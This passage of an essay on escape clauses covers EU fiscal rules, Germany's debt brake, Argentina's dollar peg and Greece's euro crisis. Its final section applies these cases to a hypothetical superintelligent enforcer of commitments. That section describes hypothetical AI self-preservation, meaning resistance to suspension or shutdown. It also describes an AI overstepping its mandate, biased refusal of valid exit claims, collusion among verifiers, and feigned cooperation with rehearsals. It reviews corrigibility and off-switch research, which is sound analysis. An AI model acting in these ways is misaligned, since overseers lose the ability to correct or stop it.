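With only 27 countries, a difference of 13 percentage points is far too small to rule out chance. It nearly disappears if the first group also includes Bulgaria and Hungary, which the Commission said had done too little to correct their deficits. The share at fault is then nine out of 19, or 47 percent. The clause also raises the limit for countries that have it, so they should find it easier to comply even if their budgets are no more careful. And governments chose whether to apply, so the groups may have differed from the start.

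These figures are not good evidence that the escape clause made governments follow the rest of the rule more faithfully, or that it made them careless about it. A better test would compare the same countries' compliance before and after they gained an escape clause, and include countries outside the EU.

### Germany's debt brake

In Germany, an independent court can strike down misuse of the escape clause in the debt brake, which parliament added to the constitution in 2009. The debt brake normally limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP, or about €15 billion a year at 2024 GDP. The structural deficit is adjusted for the business cycle, so the limit already permits more borrowing in an ordinary recession.

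In a natural disaster or an unusual emergency, a majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can vote to exceed the limit, but they must adopt a repayment plan at the same time. A governing coalition usually has this majority, so the vote alone is a weak obstacle. The Bundestag used the clause for the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 and again in 2022.

It had authorized €240 billion of borrowing for 2021, but the government did not need €60 billion of it. In early 2022 a new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats moved the unused authorization to a fund for climate and energy projects. The fund could borrow the money in later years, when the debt brake would again apply. The coalition argued that public investment would help the economy recover from the pandemic. The €60 billion equaled about four years of ordinary structural borrowing.

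Members of parliament from the conservative opposition, the CDU/CSU, took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court. On 15 November 2023 it declared the transfer void for three reasons:

- The government had not adequately explained how the spending would help overcome the pandemic emergency.
- Permission to borrow in an emergency applies to the year for which parliament declares it, so the government could not save it for later years.
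- Parliament had changed the 2021 budget after 2021 was over.

The court left parliament some freedom to judge whether an emergency exists and how to respond, but the government must explain how the response is connected to the emergency, and in more detail the longer the emergency lasts. This requirement limits the kind of delay seen after 1815, when Pitt's successors kept using an old emergency to justify new postponements. It also covers misuse that begins later, which a check at the start of the pandemic could not have caught because the emergency was undoubtedly real.

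The ruling immediately took the €60 billion out of the climate fund, and doubts about other special funds forced the government to rewrite its budget. In December 2023 the Bundestag declared an emergency for 2023 as well, the fourth year in a row. The coalition then argued for months about how to pay for its plans. Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted another emergency declaration because of the war in Ukraine, but his finance minister, Christian Lindner, refused. Scholz dismissed him in November 2024, and the coalition collapsed.

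### From the clause to the constitution

After winning the February 2025 election, the conservative CDU/CSU agreed with the Social Democrats to change the rule. The amendment exempted defence and some other security spending above 1 percent of GDP from the debt brake, with no upper limit or end date. It allowed a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects over 12 years, more than eight times the €60 billion that the CDU/CSU had gone to court over. It also let the German states together borrow up to 0.35 percent of GDP.

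The court's ruling may have led Germany to amend its constitution instead of using the emergency clause, since the coalition could no longer use old emergency credit and fell apart over whether to declare a new emergency. The ruling probably explains the infrastructure fund better than the looser rule for defence, because it had closed off the easier way to pay for similar projects. Germany might well have loosened the rule for defence whatever the court had decided. It had already amended its constitution in 2022, more than a year before the ruling, to allow a €100 billion fund for its armed forces, and in early 2025 there were new doubts about American protection of Europe.

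Amending the constitution still had advantages. An amendment needs two thirds of the votes in both houses of parliament, so the coalition could not pass it alone. The public could also see how much borrowing it was being asked to accept. The 2022 transfer had needed only an ordinary majority and a generous reading of the word "emergency". But money borrowed under the emergency clause comes with a repayment plan and a duty to return to the limit, while the defence exemption is permanent.

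The safeguard was also weaker than it looked. In the newly elected Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left party together held just over a third of the seats, enough to block the amendment. The outgoing Bundestag therefore passed it in March 2025, before the new members took their seats. Voters had no chance to judge the change before it became final, as they would have under Sweden's old rule for its gold-standard laws, and the conservatives had campaigned on keeping the debt brake.

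Now that Germany's national limit is looser, the EU's limits matter more. The Commission forecasts a German deficit of 4.1 percent of GDP in 2026, or 3.3 percent after allowing for the defence clause, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Aufrüstung rettet Haushalt*. Defence therefore explains only part of the excess over 3 percent. The Commission acknowledged this but decided not to open a procedure because the unexplained part was small and the forecast uncertain, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Ue, la Germania sfora sul deficit*.

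One EU official also described the rules as asymmetric, because the clause can help keep a country out of a deficit procedure but cannot help it leave one. The Commission's treatment of Italy does not fit this description well. EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) reports that the Commission may close Italy's procedure in spring 2027, and that it took the clause into account when forecasting that Italy's deficit will stay below 3 percent.

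Ten EU countries are in a deficit procedure, and the Commission is taking no further steps against eight of them for now. *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, calling compliance "imperative" for the credibility of the rules. The EU has never fined a government for an excessive deficit, so a minister who finds the escape clause too narrow can also break the rule.

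## What happens when a commitment has no exit?

Governments tend to interpret escape clauses too broadly, so one remedy is to leave them out. If wage setters and lenders don't expect an exit, they don't have to allow for one. The prohibitive penalty in Obstfeld's model has the same purpose. Argentina made such a commitment in 1991 and broke it in January 2002. The members of the euro also made one, and so far none has left.

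### One peso, one dollar

In February 1991 Argentine prices were rising by 27 percent a month, after a hyperinflation and several failed attempts to stop it. Congress responded in March with the Convertibility Law (Congreso Nacional, *Ley 23.928, conocida como ley de Convertibilidad*, 1991). From 1 April the central bank had to sell dollars at 10,000 australes each and take the australes it received out of circulation. Its freely available gold and foreign currency had to equal at least 100 percent of the monetary base. The law also banned contracts that linked debts, prices or wages to inflation. In January 1992 a new peso replaced 10,000 australes, so one peso was worth one dollar.

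No article of the law let the government suspend the promise for a war, a banking panic or anything else. The peso could leave the peg only by rising above par, which was possible because the law capped the price of a dollar but let the central bank buy dollars at market prices. De la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler (2003), in *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs*, recall that Domingo Cavallo, then economy minister, used to insist on this. By law, the country would leave the peg once the peso had become a strong international currency.

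The 100 percent backing was a little weaker than it sounds, because up to a third of the reserves could be the government's own dollar bonds, valued at market prices. Suppose $10 billion in foreign assets and $5 billion in these bonds backed a monetary base of 15 billion pesos. If investors began to fear a default and the bonds lost 40 percent of their value, the backing would fall to $13 billion just when people wanted dollars.

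For several years the law worked well. Inflation fell to single digits in 1993, and growth averaged nearly 6 percent a year between 1991 and 1998. In 1995 a crisis in Mexico set off a run on Argentine banks, which lost almost 20 percent of their deposits within weeks. The peg survived, and many people, including the IMF's staff, became more confident in it.

### Why leaving became so expensive

Argentines could write contracts in dollars, and increasingly did. By the late 1990s, according to the IMF's *Lessons from the Crisis in Argentina* (2003), more than half of the banks' assets and liabilities and 90 percent of the public debt were in foreign currency. Many of the borrowers earned pesos. At one peso to the dollar, a shopkeeper with an income of 25,000 pesos a year and a debt of $50,000 owed two years' income. At the late 2002 rate of 3.4 pesos to the dollar, the same debt would be 170,000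 pesos, or nearly seven years' income. If many such borrowers defaulted, their banks would fail too.

A prudent regulator would have made these loans more expensive, but de la Torre and colleagues argue that the government could not do so without suggesting that it thought a devaluation was possible. For the same reason, it avoided borrowing in pesos at home, which already cost more than borrowing in dollars, and let privatized utilities set their charges in dollars. De la Torre and colleagues compare the dollar contracts to Hernán Cortés burning his ships so that his crew could not turn back. The more people owed in dollars, the harder it was to believe that a government would choose to devalue.

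The IMF doubts that the peg caused the dollar contracts. Savers who trusted the peg should have preferred peso deposits, which paid more interest, and borrowers who distrusted it should have avoided dollar loans. This is a good objection to the idea that a fully credible peg leads people to save and borrow in dollars. It matters less for the account by de la Torre and colleagues, in which savers never quite trusted the peg and the government was afraid to discourage dollar lending. After decades of inflation, Argentines might well have saved in dollars under any monetary arrangement.

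The cost of leaving would fall on shopkeepers, depositors and banks, so it was not the private penalty that Obstfeld had in mind. Nor did it remove the risk of self-fulfilling fears. The high cost reassured investors in calm times, and peso interest rates were only slightly above dollar rates, but the gap widened sharply in turbulent times, when investors remembered how much they stood to lose.

### From recession to the deposit freeze

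Economic conditions turned against Argentina in 1998. Russia defaulted in August, and foreign capital became scarce. Export prices fell, the dollar rose against the euro, and Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued in January 1999. By one estimate that de la Torre and colleagues cite, the peso was overvalued by about 50 percent in 2000. To correct this without a devaluation, Argentine prices would have had to fall by about a third relative to foreign ones.

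| Year | Growth in output | Change in consumer prices | Reserves, excluding gold | Pesos per dollar at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.8% | 0.7% | $24.8 billion | 1.0 |
| 1999 | −3.4% | −1.8% | $26.3 billion | 1.0 |
| 2000 | −0.8% | −0.7% | $25.1 billion | 1.0 |
| 2001 | −4.4% | −1.5% | $14.6 billion | 1.0 |
| 2002 | −10.9% | 41.0% | $10.5 billion | 3.4 |

Prices in Argentina fell by about 4 percent in the three years to 2001. That was far too little, and because the dollar was rising, the peso ended 2001 about 8 percent stronger, after allowing for inflation, against the currencies of Argentina's trading partners than at the end of 1998. These figures come from *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), a review of the Fund's own conduct by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office.

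The promise had no exit, but during 2001 the government found ways around it. Cavallo returned as economy minister that spring. He taxed imports and subsidized exports, which in effect devalued the peso for trade only, and announced that the peso would one day follow the euro as well as the dollar. He also removed the limit on the central bank's emergency lending to banks. De la Torre and colleagues think this effectively ended the rule on issuing money, although the bank did not exceed the old limit that year. The federal government and the provinces, short of cash, paid some of their bills in small-denomination bonds that people used as money. By the end of 2001 these bonds amounted to about 26 percent of the pesos in circulation.

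Between December 2000 and November 2001, 47 of Argentina's 50 largest banks lost deposits. On average, these banks lost about 40 percent of their peso time deposits but only 5 percent of their dollar ones, and their deposits in dollar savings and current accounts grew. Healthy banks lost deposits as well as weak ones. De la Torre and colleagues conclude that depositors first fled the peso and later the banks, which they expected a devaluation to ruin.

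On 1 December 2001 the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Riots followed, President Fernando de la Rúa resigned, and the country defaulted on its debt. Congress ended the peg on 6 January 2002. The new president, Eduardo Duhalde, had signed the Convertibility Law in 1991 as head of the Senate.

The government then converted dollar contracts into pesos by decree, at one peso per dollar for bank loans and 1.4 for deposits. Someone with $10,000 in the bank now had 14,000 pesos, worth about $4,100 at the end of the year, before an adjustment for inflation. Someone who owed $10,000 now owed 10,000 pesos, or about $2,900. This left the banks with the difference, and the government promised to compensate them with bonds although it was bankrupt. The peso reached a low of 3.90 to the dollar in June, and unemployment rose above 20 percent.

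### How much of this was due to the missing exit?

Argentina's output fell by about 18 percent between 1998 and 2002. Economists disagree about the cause, but most blame some mixture of the budget, the dollar peg and events abroad.

Fiscal policy was weak but not reckless. The official deficit averaged about 1.5 percent of GDP between 1992 and 1998, but spending outside the budget, much of it court-ordered pension payments, raised yearly borrowing above 3 percent. Public debt rose from 38 percent of GDP in 1997 to 62 percent in 2001. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office argues that a government with surpluses in the good years could have borrowed its way through the recession and would have avoided the funding crisis of 2001. This seems right, but borrowing would not have made Argentine goods cheaper, so a painful adjustment would still have been necessary.

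External shocks explain the timing of Argentina's recession better than its length. De la Torre and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that the slowdown in foreign capital hit Argentina less severely in 1999 than it hit other Latin American countries, and that the sharp reversal in 2000 and 2001 had mainly domestic causes.

The missing exit accounts for only part of the peg's damage, because a peg with an escape clause would also have kept the peso too strong until someone used the clause. The lack of an exit let dollar debts accumulate and made it dangerous to prepare for leaving. After Brazil's devaluation, the IMF's staff began to study how Argentina might leave the peg. They did not raise the subject with the government, partly because they feared a leak would set off an attack on the peso. When the IMF increased its lending in January 2001, the government refused to discuss alternatives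 and the IMF did not insist. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office considers the lack of an exit strategy a more serious mistake than the loan.

De la Torre and colleagues think the government chose the worst available exit when the peg collapsed. They would have left existing contracts in dollars and merged the pesos and the emergency bonds into a new floating currency for wages and everyday payments. Many borrowers would still have gone bankrupt, but savers would have had less reason to run. They point to Ecuador, where the announcement in January 2000 that the country would adopt the dollar brought deposits back even though the government was in default and many large banks were insolvent. They admit that their proposal benefits from hindsight. But a written clause could have settled the choice of currency for old contracts in 1991, when savers and borrowers could still have allowed for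 it.

Output fell by 8 percent while the peg held and by another 11 percent in the year it ended. The peg, the budget and the shocks together caused the first loss. Much of the second came from the disorder, though a default and a large devaluation would have hurt even with good preparation. Brazil gave up a softer peg in 1999, and its output did not fall that year. But Brazilians owed much less in dollars, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of an exit clause.

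### The euro's legal position

The EU treaties require a country that adopts the euro to fix the conversion rate of its old currency irrevocably. They describe how to join but contain no procedure for leaving. As the Greek debt crisis was beginning, Phoebus Athanassiou, a lawyer at the European Central Bank (ECB), concluded in *Withdrawal and Expulsion from the EU and EMU* (2009) that a country could not legally leave the currency while staying in the Union, and that expelling it would be nearly impossible. The IMFS's *Working Paper on the legal questions of replacing or supplementing the euro* (2016) summarizes a similar opinion by Helmut Siekmann, who adds that the other members could not give permission to leave and that a member may not introduce a parallel currency. The ban on parallel currencies would rule out emergency bonds like Argentina's if they became a currency in their own right.

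Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since December 2009, lets a member country leave the EU altogether, in accordance with its own constitution. The country notifies the other governments and negotiates terms with them. Its membership ends when the agreement takes effect or, if there is none, two years after the notification, unless all the governments agree to extend the talks.

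This procedure would work badly as a monetary escape clause. Depositors would have up to two years' notice of a new and probably weaker currency, and could move their savings to another country in an afternoon. The departing country would also lose its place in the single market and its vote in the Union, neither of which has much to do with its exchange rate. Britain gave notice under Article 50 in 2017 and left in 2020 without such a run on its banks, but it had always kept the pound.

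The members could amend the treaties to add a better exit, but all of them would have to agree. A government that simply issued its own currency would risk having the European Court of Justice strike down the decision, according to Euromoney's *Can Greece abandon the euro without quitting the EU?*

### Greece in 2015

Greece had a budget deficit of about 15 percent of GDP in 2009 and soon could no longer borrow from private lenders. From 2010 it received rescue loans in return for spending cuts and tax rises. Its output fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, and unemployment passed 27 percent. In January 2015 voters elected a government that promised to end the loans' conditions and keep the euro.

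By June, Greece's talks with its lenders were failing. Peers (2015), a specialist in EU law, wrote that Greece could not legally leave the euro or be expelled from it, but that the ECB could make it very difficult to stay. Greek banks were replacing lost deposits with emergency loans, which the ECB could block, and they needed access to the euro payment system. If the ECB restricted either, Greece might have to issue its own money to keep the banks open. Peers thought Greece might challenge a restriction in court, but a judgment would probably have come too late to help the banks.

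On 28 June, after the government called a referendum on the lenders' terms, the ECB refused to raise the limit on emergency loans. The banks closed the next day and stayed shut for three weeks, and depositors could withdraw €60 a day. On 5 July, 61 percent of voters rejected the terms. The German finance ministry then proposed that Greece either accept stricter conditions or take a "time-out" from the euro for at least five years, with some debt relief. Finance ministers included the idea in a draft for the euro area's leaders, who dropped it. On 13 July Greece agreed to new loans of up to €86 billion, on conditions at least as hard as those its voters had rejected.

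The time-out was an escape clause proposed during an emergency. It had no legal basis, and the draft did not say what would trigger an exit for other members or at what exchange rate Greece would return. Adopting it could have led savers in other weak countries to move their money abroad. If they saw a one-in-ten chance of a similar time-out within a year and expected the new currency to lose 40 percent, they would expect to lose 4 percent by leaving their money at home, while moving it to a German bank would cost almost nothing.

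### Did the missing clause hold the euro together?

This calculation is the best argument for leaving the clause out. A written exit would have given depositors in Portugal, Spain and Italy something definite to fear whenever their governments were in trouble. In July 2015, when the alternative was an exit with no rules, the Greek government accepted terms it had campaigned against, which is consistent with the argument.

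But omitting the clause did not stop people from expecting an exit. In the summer of 2012 investors were charging Spain and Italy higher interest partly because they feared a return to national currencies, although the treaties had not changed. The fear subsided after Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, promised in July to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the bank announced that it could buy the bonds of countries in difficulty. Spain's ten-year borrowing cost fell from over 7 percent to little more than 5 percent by the end of the year, though the ECB had bought no bonds under the plan. A lender that could create euros without limit did more to keep the currency together than the missing clause, and Argentina had no such lender for its dollars.

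There is also evidence for the opposite claim, that the missing exit deepened the adjustment. Argentina grew by almost 9 percent in 2003 and had regained its 1998 output by 2005. Greece still has not regained its pre-crisis output. With its own currency, it could have devalued to make its exports and tourism cheaper overnight, instead of waiting for unemployment to push down wages.

However, the comparison with Argentina makes devaluation look better than it would have been for Greece. Argentina stopped paying most of its private creditors and soon benefited from rising prices for its farm exports. Greece would have had to close a large deficit under any currency. By 2015 its public debt was about 180 percent of GDP, mostly owed to other governments and official lenders under contracts that Greek law could not rewrite. If a new drachma had lost half its value, these debts would have doubled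 relative to Greek output, unless the lenders forgave part of them. An exit in 2010, when more of the debt was still under Greek law, might have been less damaging, but it would have hit banks across Europe when they were weakest.

An orderly exit would therefore probably have helped Greece most early in the crisis, when it was also most dangerous for everyone else. Whether it was right to leave out an exit clause depends on how much weight one gives to the other members, and a Greek worker who lost a job in 2011 had good reason to judge that differently from a saver in Lisbon.

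Neither Argentina nor Greece needed an exit clause to leave. Britain had left gold in 1931 without one that fitted the circumstances, and Argentina's Congress ended its peg over a weekend. The Greek parliament could have passed a drachma law just as quickly, whatever a court later said about it. But without an exit clause, nobody had agreed on a date, an exchange rate or the treatment of old contracts, so a government that left would have to improvise all of them during a bank run. In 2015 that prospect and the offer of €86 billion kept Greece in the euro. The same prospect had kept Argentina on its peg through three years of recession. By December 2001, however, the IMF had stopped lending and the banks had stopped paying out, so the government had little to gain by staying.

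## Could people leave superintelligent enforcement without the exit being abused?

Argentina's Congress could end the country's peg over a weekend because nobody had the power to stop it. Under superintelligent enforcement, people would have an AI far more capable than any human uphold a commitment even against their later wishes, and a written exit might be their only way out. No such system exists, so the evidence on whether an exit could work comes from political theory, simple mathematical models and comparisons with human institutions.

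Suppose a country with a history of inflation gives a superintelligent system sole control of its central bank's accounts. The system must hold the currency at 10 crowns to the dollar, but an escape clause suspends the peg during a major war or natural disaster. The government could abuse the clause by calling a poor harvest a disaster just before an election. A faction could do the same, such as debtors who want to repay their loans in cheaper crowns.

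The enforcer could abuse its position too. After a real earthquake, it might refuse to release the accounts, or publish damage estimates just below the level that triggers the clause. It might also make people dependent on it, even without bad intent. A central bank that no longer sets policy has little reason to train economists. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper about the world around 2049, describes such a decline, in which experts who can forecast long-term risks leave institutions that only react to crises. The institutions could rebuild this expertise in principle, but would not pay for it while more urgent needs competed for the money.

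### A superintelligent authority with limits

A recent preprint examines an arrangement much like this one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls it bounded superintelligent authority and sets five conditions:

- An AI system that far exceeds human abilities in many areas of government holds a defined role.
- A constitution limits it to a specified task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty.
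- National, regional and local governments keep all their other powers.
- Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
- People must reauthorize the arrangement periodically.

Rost also assumes that the system tries to carry out its mandate. The failures he finds would therefore remain even if engineers had largely solved the alignment problem (making an AI pursue the goals people intend).

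He applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research, and tries each one first on a human institution.

| Test | Human comparison | Problem with a superintelligence | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Risk-scoring software in criminal sentencing | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its performance | Contingent |
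| Corrigibility | Roman dictators and emergency powers | It could resist correction | Contingent, but contested |
| Non-domination | European Commission | People cannot effectively contest its power | Structural, needs new theory |
| Limited scope | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | People keep giving it more to do | Structural, better design may help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural, better design may help |

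Four of the six failures are structural, which means they persist however engineers build the system. Contingent failures depend on the present state of technology, so progress could remove them.

Leaving would become harder each time the enforcer took on another task, even though each step could be lawful. Rost expects legislatures to hand over more tasks because the system did the first one well. In a crisis, it might also act beyond its mandate and people might approve afterwards. The boundaries between tasks are vague too. The crown's enforcer might take over bank supervision in this way, and then the budget.

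Rost calls corrigibility both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical. He compares a corrigible superintelligence to a Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. But a dictator was a man whom others could punish for staying, while a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept limits that it could overcome.

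Rost considers three reasons a superintelligent system might stay within limits. It might value accepting them, but ensuring that it does is the alignment problem. Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. Or it might be unable to escape, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system might conclude for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern. He therefore treats corrigibility as unsolved rather than impossible.

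Rost's most useful point for an escape clause is that a formal right to override the system is of little use if people can't exercise it in practice. The crown's parliament could vote to suspend the peg, but the vote would change little if only the superintelligence could run the payment system. Rost adds that several safeguards would fail together, because people would need to be able to assess a superintelligence independently to understand its reasons, judge its results or contest its decisions. When a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still judge its results and replace its governors.

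An obvious objection is that the argument is circular. Rost takes his tests from theories that require rulers to give reasons citizens can understand, and applies them to a system defined by abilities that humans lack. He replies that the tests give mixed results for human institutions, so they are not rigged, and that the failures reveal an assumption political theorists had never needed to state. The first part of the reply is weak, because tests can distinguish good human institutions from bad ones and still be impossible for any superintelligence to pass. The point about overrides is less vulnerable to the objection, because people need a working way to stop the system whatever they believe makes authority legitimate.

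Rost declares a competing interest as executive director of an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI systems under this kind of asymmetry. The position gives him some reason to regard the problem as important and unsolved, but readers can check his argument themselves.

### When does an AI gain by letting people switch it off?

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study corrigibility with a game between a human and a robot. The robot can take an action worth *U* to the human, but it is uncertain what *U* is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or wait and let the human decide. The robot's goal is to maximize the human's payoff. Its gain from waiting, compared with its next best choice, is

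Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs and π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets it go ahead. A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative.

Suppose the robot believes there is a 70 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the human will stop the action if it is bad, so the robot gains 3 by leaving the switch alone. If it were 99 percent confident that the action was good, the gain would fall to 0.1.

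The result weakens when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. If the human in the numerical example decides wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth 5 to a robot that is 70 percent confident, which is still more than acting at once. For a robot that is 99 percent confident, waiting is worth 7.9 and acting at once is worth 9.8. With these payoffs, the robot gains by waiting only if it is more likely to be wrong than the human is.

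This is a serious difficulty for binding commitments, which the game does not include. People bind themselves because they expect their later wishes to mislead them. An enforcer built on that assumption would have reason to treat a request to leave as a mistake, much as the car treats the toddler. A more capable enforcer would make this worse, because the person asking to leave would more often be the one likely to be wrong.

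The paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes particular patterns of belief and human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Both leave out private information, and a superintelligence would have a lot of it.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, add it with an example about deleting files. A human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. An AI assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

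| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The best plan therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking the human, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

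Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI never needs to defer to a human if it knows everything she knows, but can always defer if it can tell her everything it has observed. This offers some hope for an exit, because an honest enforcer could pass on its evidence and leave the decision to people. But if there is more evidence than people can absorb, the enforcer can communicate only part of it, and limited communication can sometimes make an AI defer less. Giving people more information can have the same effect. In another version of the example, the assistant asks less often once the human can see the full version number, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. More openness may therefore improve decisions without keeping people in charge of them.

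These models assume an AI that is already trying to serve people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls this a difficult open problem and proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts changes to it. The modified system should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, and should not try to prevent or cause the press. If the method works for highly capable systems, it would suit an enforcer better than uncertainty about what people want, because the enforcer would not need to trust people's judgment.

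*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires that, in certain circumstances *C*, a system not try to prevent a request to shut it down. This is close to a rule-bound escape clause for the off switch, but it leaves open who determines whether *C* applies.

### Commitments that could outlast the people who made them

A mistake in the exit clause might be very hard to correct. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

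The argument is that digital error correction can preserve a detailed statement of goals without loss, and that copies in many places would protect it from accidents. A system's goals might still change as it learned from experience. The institution could then restart an original copy and ask for its judgment, or take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different histories. If the institution also had uncontested military and economic power, it could prevent anyone from building a rival.

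Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares using AGI to enforce a constitution to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle disputes about the US Constitution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AGI-enforced agreements could persist even after both sides regret them. Monetary commitments have never been that strong, because governments could always break them if they accepted the consequences.

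Finnveden and colleagues claim that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. They suggest that perhaps almost nobody would create one whose goal its founders could not later change. They also assume a solution to the alignment problem, which they say nobody has found yet.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, so their methods could also protect an exit. The crown's enforcer could store its escape clause with its other goals, and people could consult an original copy if a later version interpreted the clause too narrowly. But that copy would also preserve any drafting mistake. If the clause covered only wars and natural disasters, the country would have no exit when its banking system collapsed, just as Britain had none during the Depression in 1931.

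### Who would judge the exit?

An honest and capable enforcer would remove Obstfeld's main doubt about rule-bound clauses, because it would respect their limits even when a government would not. It could measure a shock that the public cannot see, open the clause only if the shock exceeded the agreed limit, and close it on time. It could also audit exits more cheaply and accurately. With a trusted verifier, a clause could list more contingencies than the one or two that Bordo and Kydland recommended.

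The same system would then decide when its own authority ends. A dishonest system could reject every claim of an emergency. Even an honest one could be biased, because a system whose goal is to hold the peg may resolve doubtful cases in the peg's favour. The public could not easily tell a wrongful rejection from a correct judgment that there was no emergency.

One remedy is to have one system enforce the commitment and others judge claims to exit. Rost thinks any workable proposal would need several systems that check one another. Suppose each of three verifiers wrongly rejects one valid claim in ten. A majority of them will wrongly reject only about 3 percent of valid claims if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if all three make the same errors. Verifiers from the same laboratory, or trained by similar methods, might well share flaws, and they could also collude.

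People can also choose triggers that they can check themselves. War is still a good one. For less visible events, checking evidence is often easier than finding it. A verifier might search millions of bank records for hidden losses, and human accountants could then examine the few dozen accounts that matter. This works much better for proving an emergency than for ruling one out, since nobody can check an assurance that the other records are clean. The clause should therefore be triggered by evidence that people can verify, and the enforcer should not be able to overrule them with evidence they are unable to check.

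### An exit that requires no reason

People could instead reserve the right to leave for any reason, but only after a delay. They might have to give a year's notice, or vote twice with an election in between, as Sweden required for changes to its gold-standard laws. Nobody would have to measure a shock, so the enforcer could dispute little except whether the votes took place.

The delay between the two votes filters out passing moods. Suppose a temporary grievance gives the supporters of leaving a majority in one vote out of five. If the votes are far enough apart to be independent, such grievances will win both only 4 percent of the time. A lasting majority would still win both, but so would a faction that controlled the government for a decade, so the rule does not prevent every abuse by the people bound by the commitment.

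A slow exit does not help in a sudden emergency, and it gives savers time to withdraw their money, as notice under Article 50 does. An enforcer that wanted to keep its power would also have time to influence the second vote or make itself harder to replace.

The remedy suggested earlier for Sweden's rule could help here too. A visible emergency would immediately trigger a short suspension, which would lapse unless people renewed it. Each renewal could require a larger majority, to prevent a series of postponements like Britain's after 1815. Leaving permanently would require two votes but no reason. This combination is inferred from monetary history, and nobody has tested it on a superintelligent enforcer.

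### Who bears the cost of leaving?

Human leaders could bear the personal penalty that Obstfeld's model requires. For example, a rule could require ministers who propose an exit to resign within a year, whether or not the exit was justified. Some ministers would then hesitate to propose an exit even when they should, as Wilson hesitated for three years to devalue sterling.

An independent enforcer could make such penalties more believable, because a government has little reason to punish itself. But the enforcer could then punish people for trying to end its authority. Having a human court impose the penalty would be safer, even though a government might capture the court.

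It is harder to identify a penalty the enforcer could face for wrongly refusing an exit. Rost points out that there is no equivalent to replacing staff when the agent is not a person. People could threaten to shut the system down, but only if it could not stop them. They could also try to give it the goal of avoiding wrongful refusals, but that requires solving the alignment problem.

If a country comes to depend on the enforcer, leaving would hurt everyone, as abandoning the dollar peg did in Argentina, where many debts were in dollars. That dependence could grow as gradually as those debts did, without a vote on whether leaving should become harder.

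Regular rehearsals could slow this down. Human officials might run the crown's payment system and defend the peg themselves for one month a year. This would keep trained staff in place and expose missing skills before an emergency. The commitment would be less secure during that month, and speculators would know the date. A successful rehearsal would not prove that the enforcer would accept a real exit, since a system that meant to refuse one would have good reason to cooperate with rehearsals.

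### Could people return?

In Newby's model, the government returned to gold because the public threatened to stop accepting paper money. Whatever the true penalty was, people outside the government could impose it. If everyone had agreed to leave a superintelligent enforcer, there might be nobody outside that agreement to insist that they return. Giving the enforcer the power to force them back would solve this, but then they would not really have left.

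A suspension with an end date again seems the best compromise. People would store the enforcer, and it would resume on the agreed day unless they voted otherwise. They could keep an exact copy, so restoring it would be technically easy, whereas a central bank that has abandoned its peg has to rebuild its reserves and its reputation. People might still reasonably refuse to restore an enforcer that had resisted the suspension.

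The effects of some exits cannot be reversed. A country can return to a currency peg after a year of inflation, but if it leaves a ban on a dangerous weapon for a year and builds the weapon, rejoining the ban does not undo the damage. For commitments like the weapons ban, the drafters have to limit what a party can do after it leaves.

### A treaty that restricts the leaver

Two proposals for limiting AI development show how rules for such an exit could be written, though states would enforce them rather than a superintelligence.

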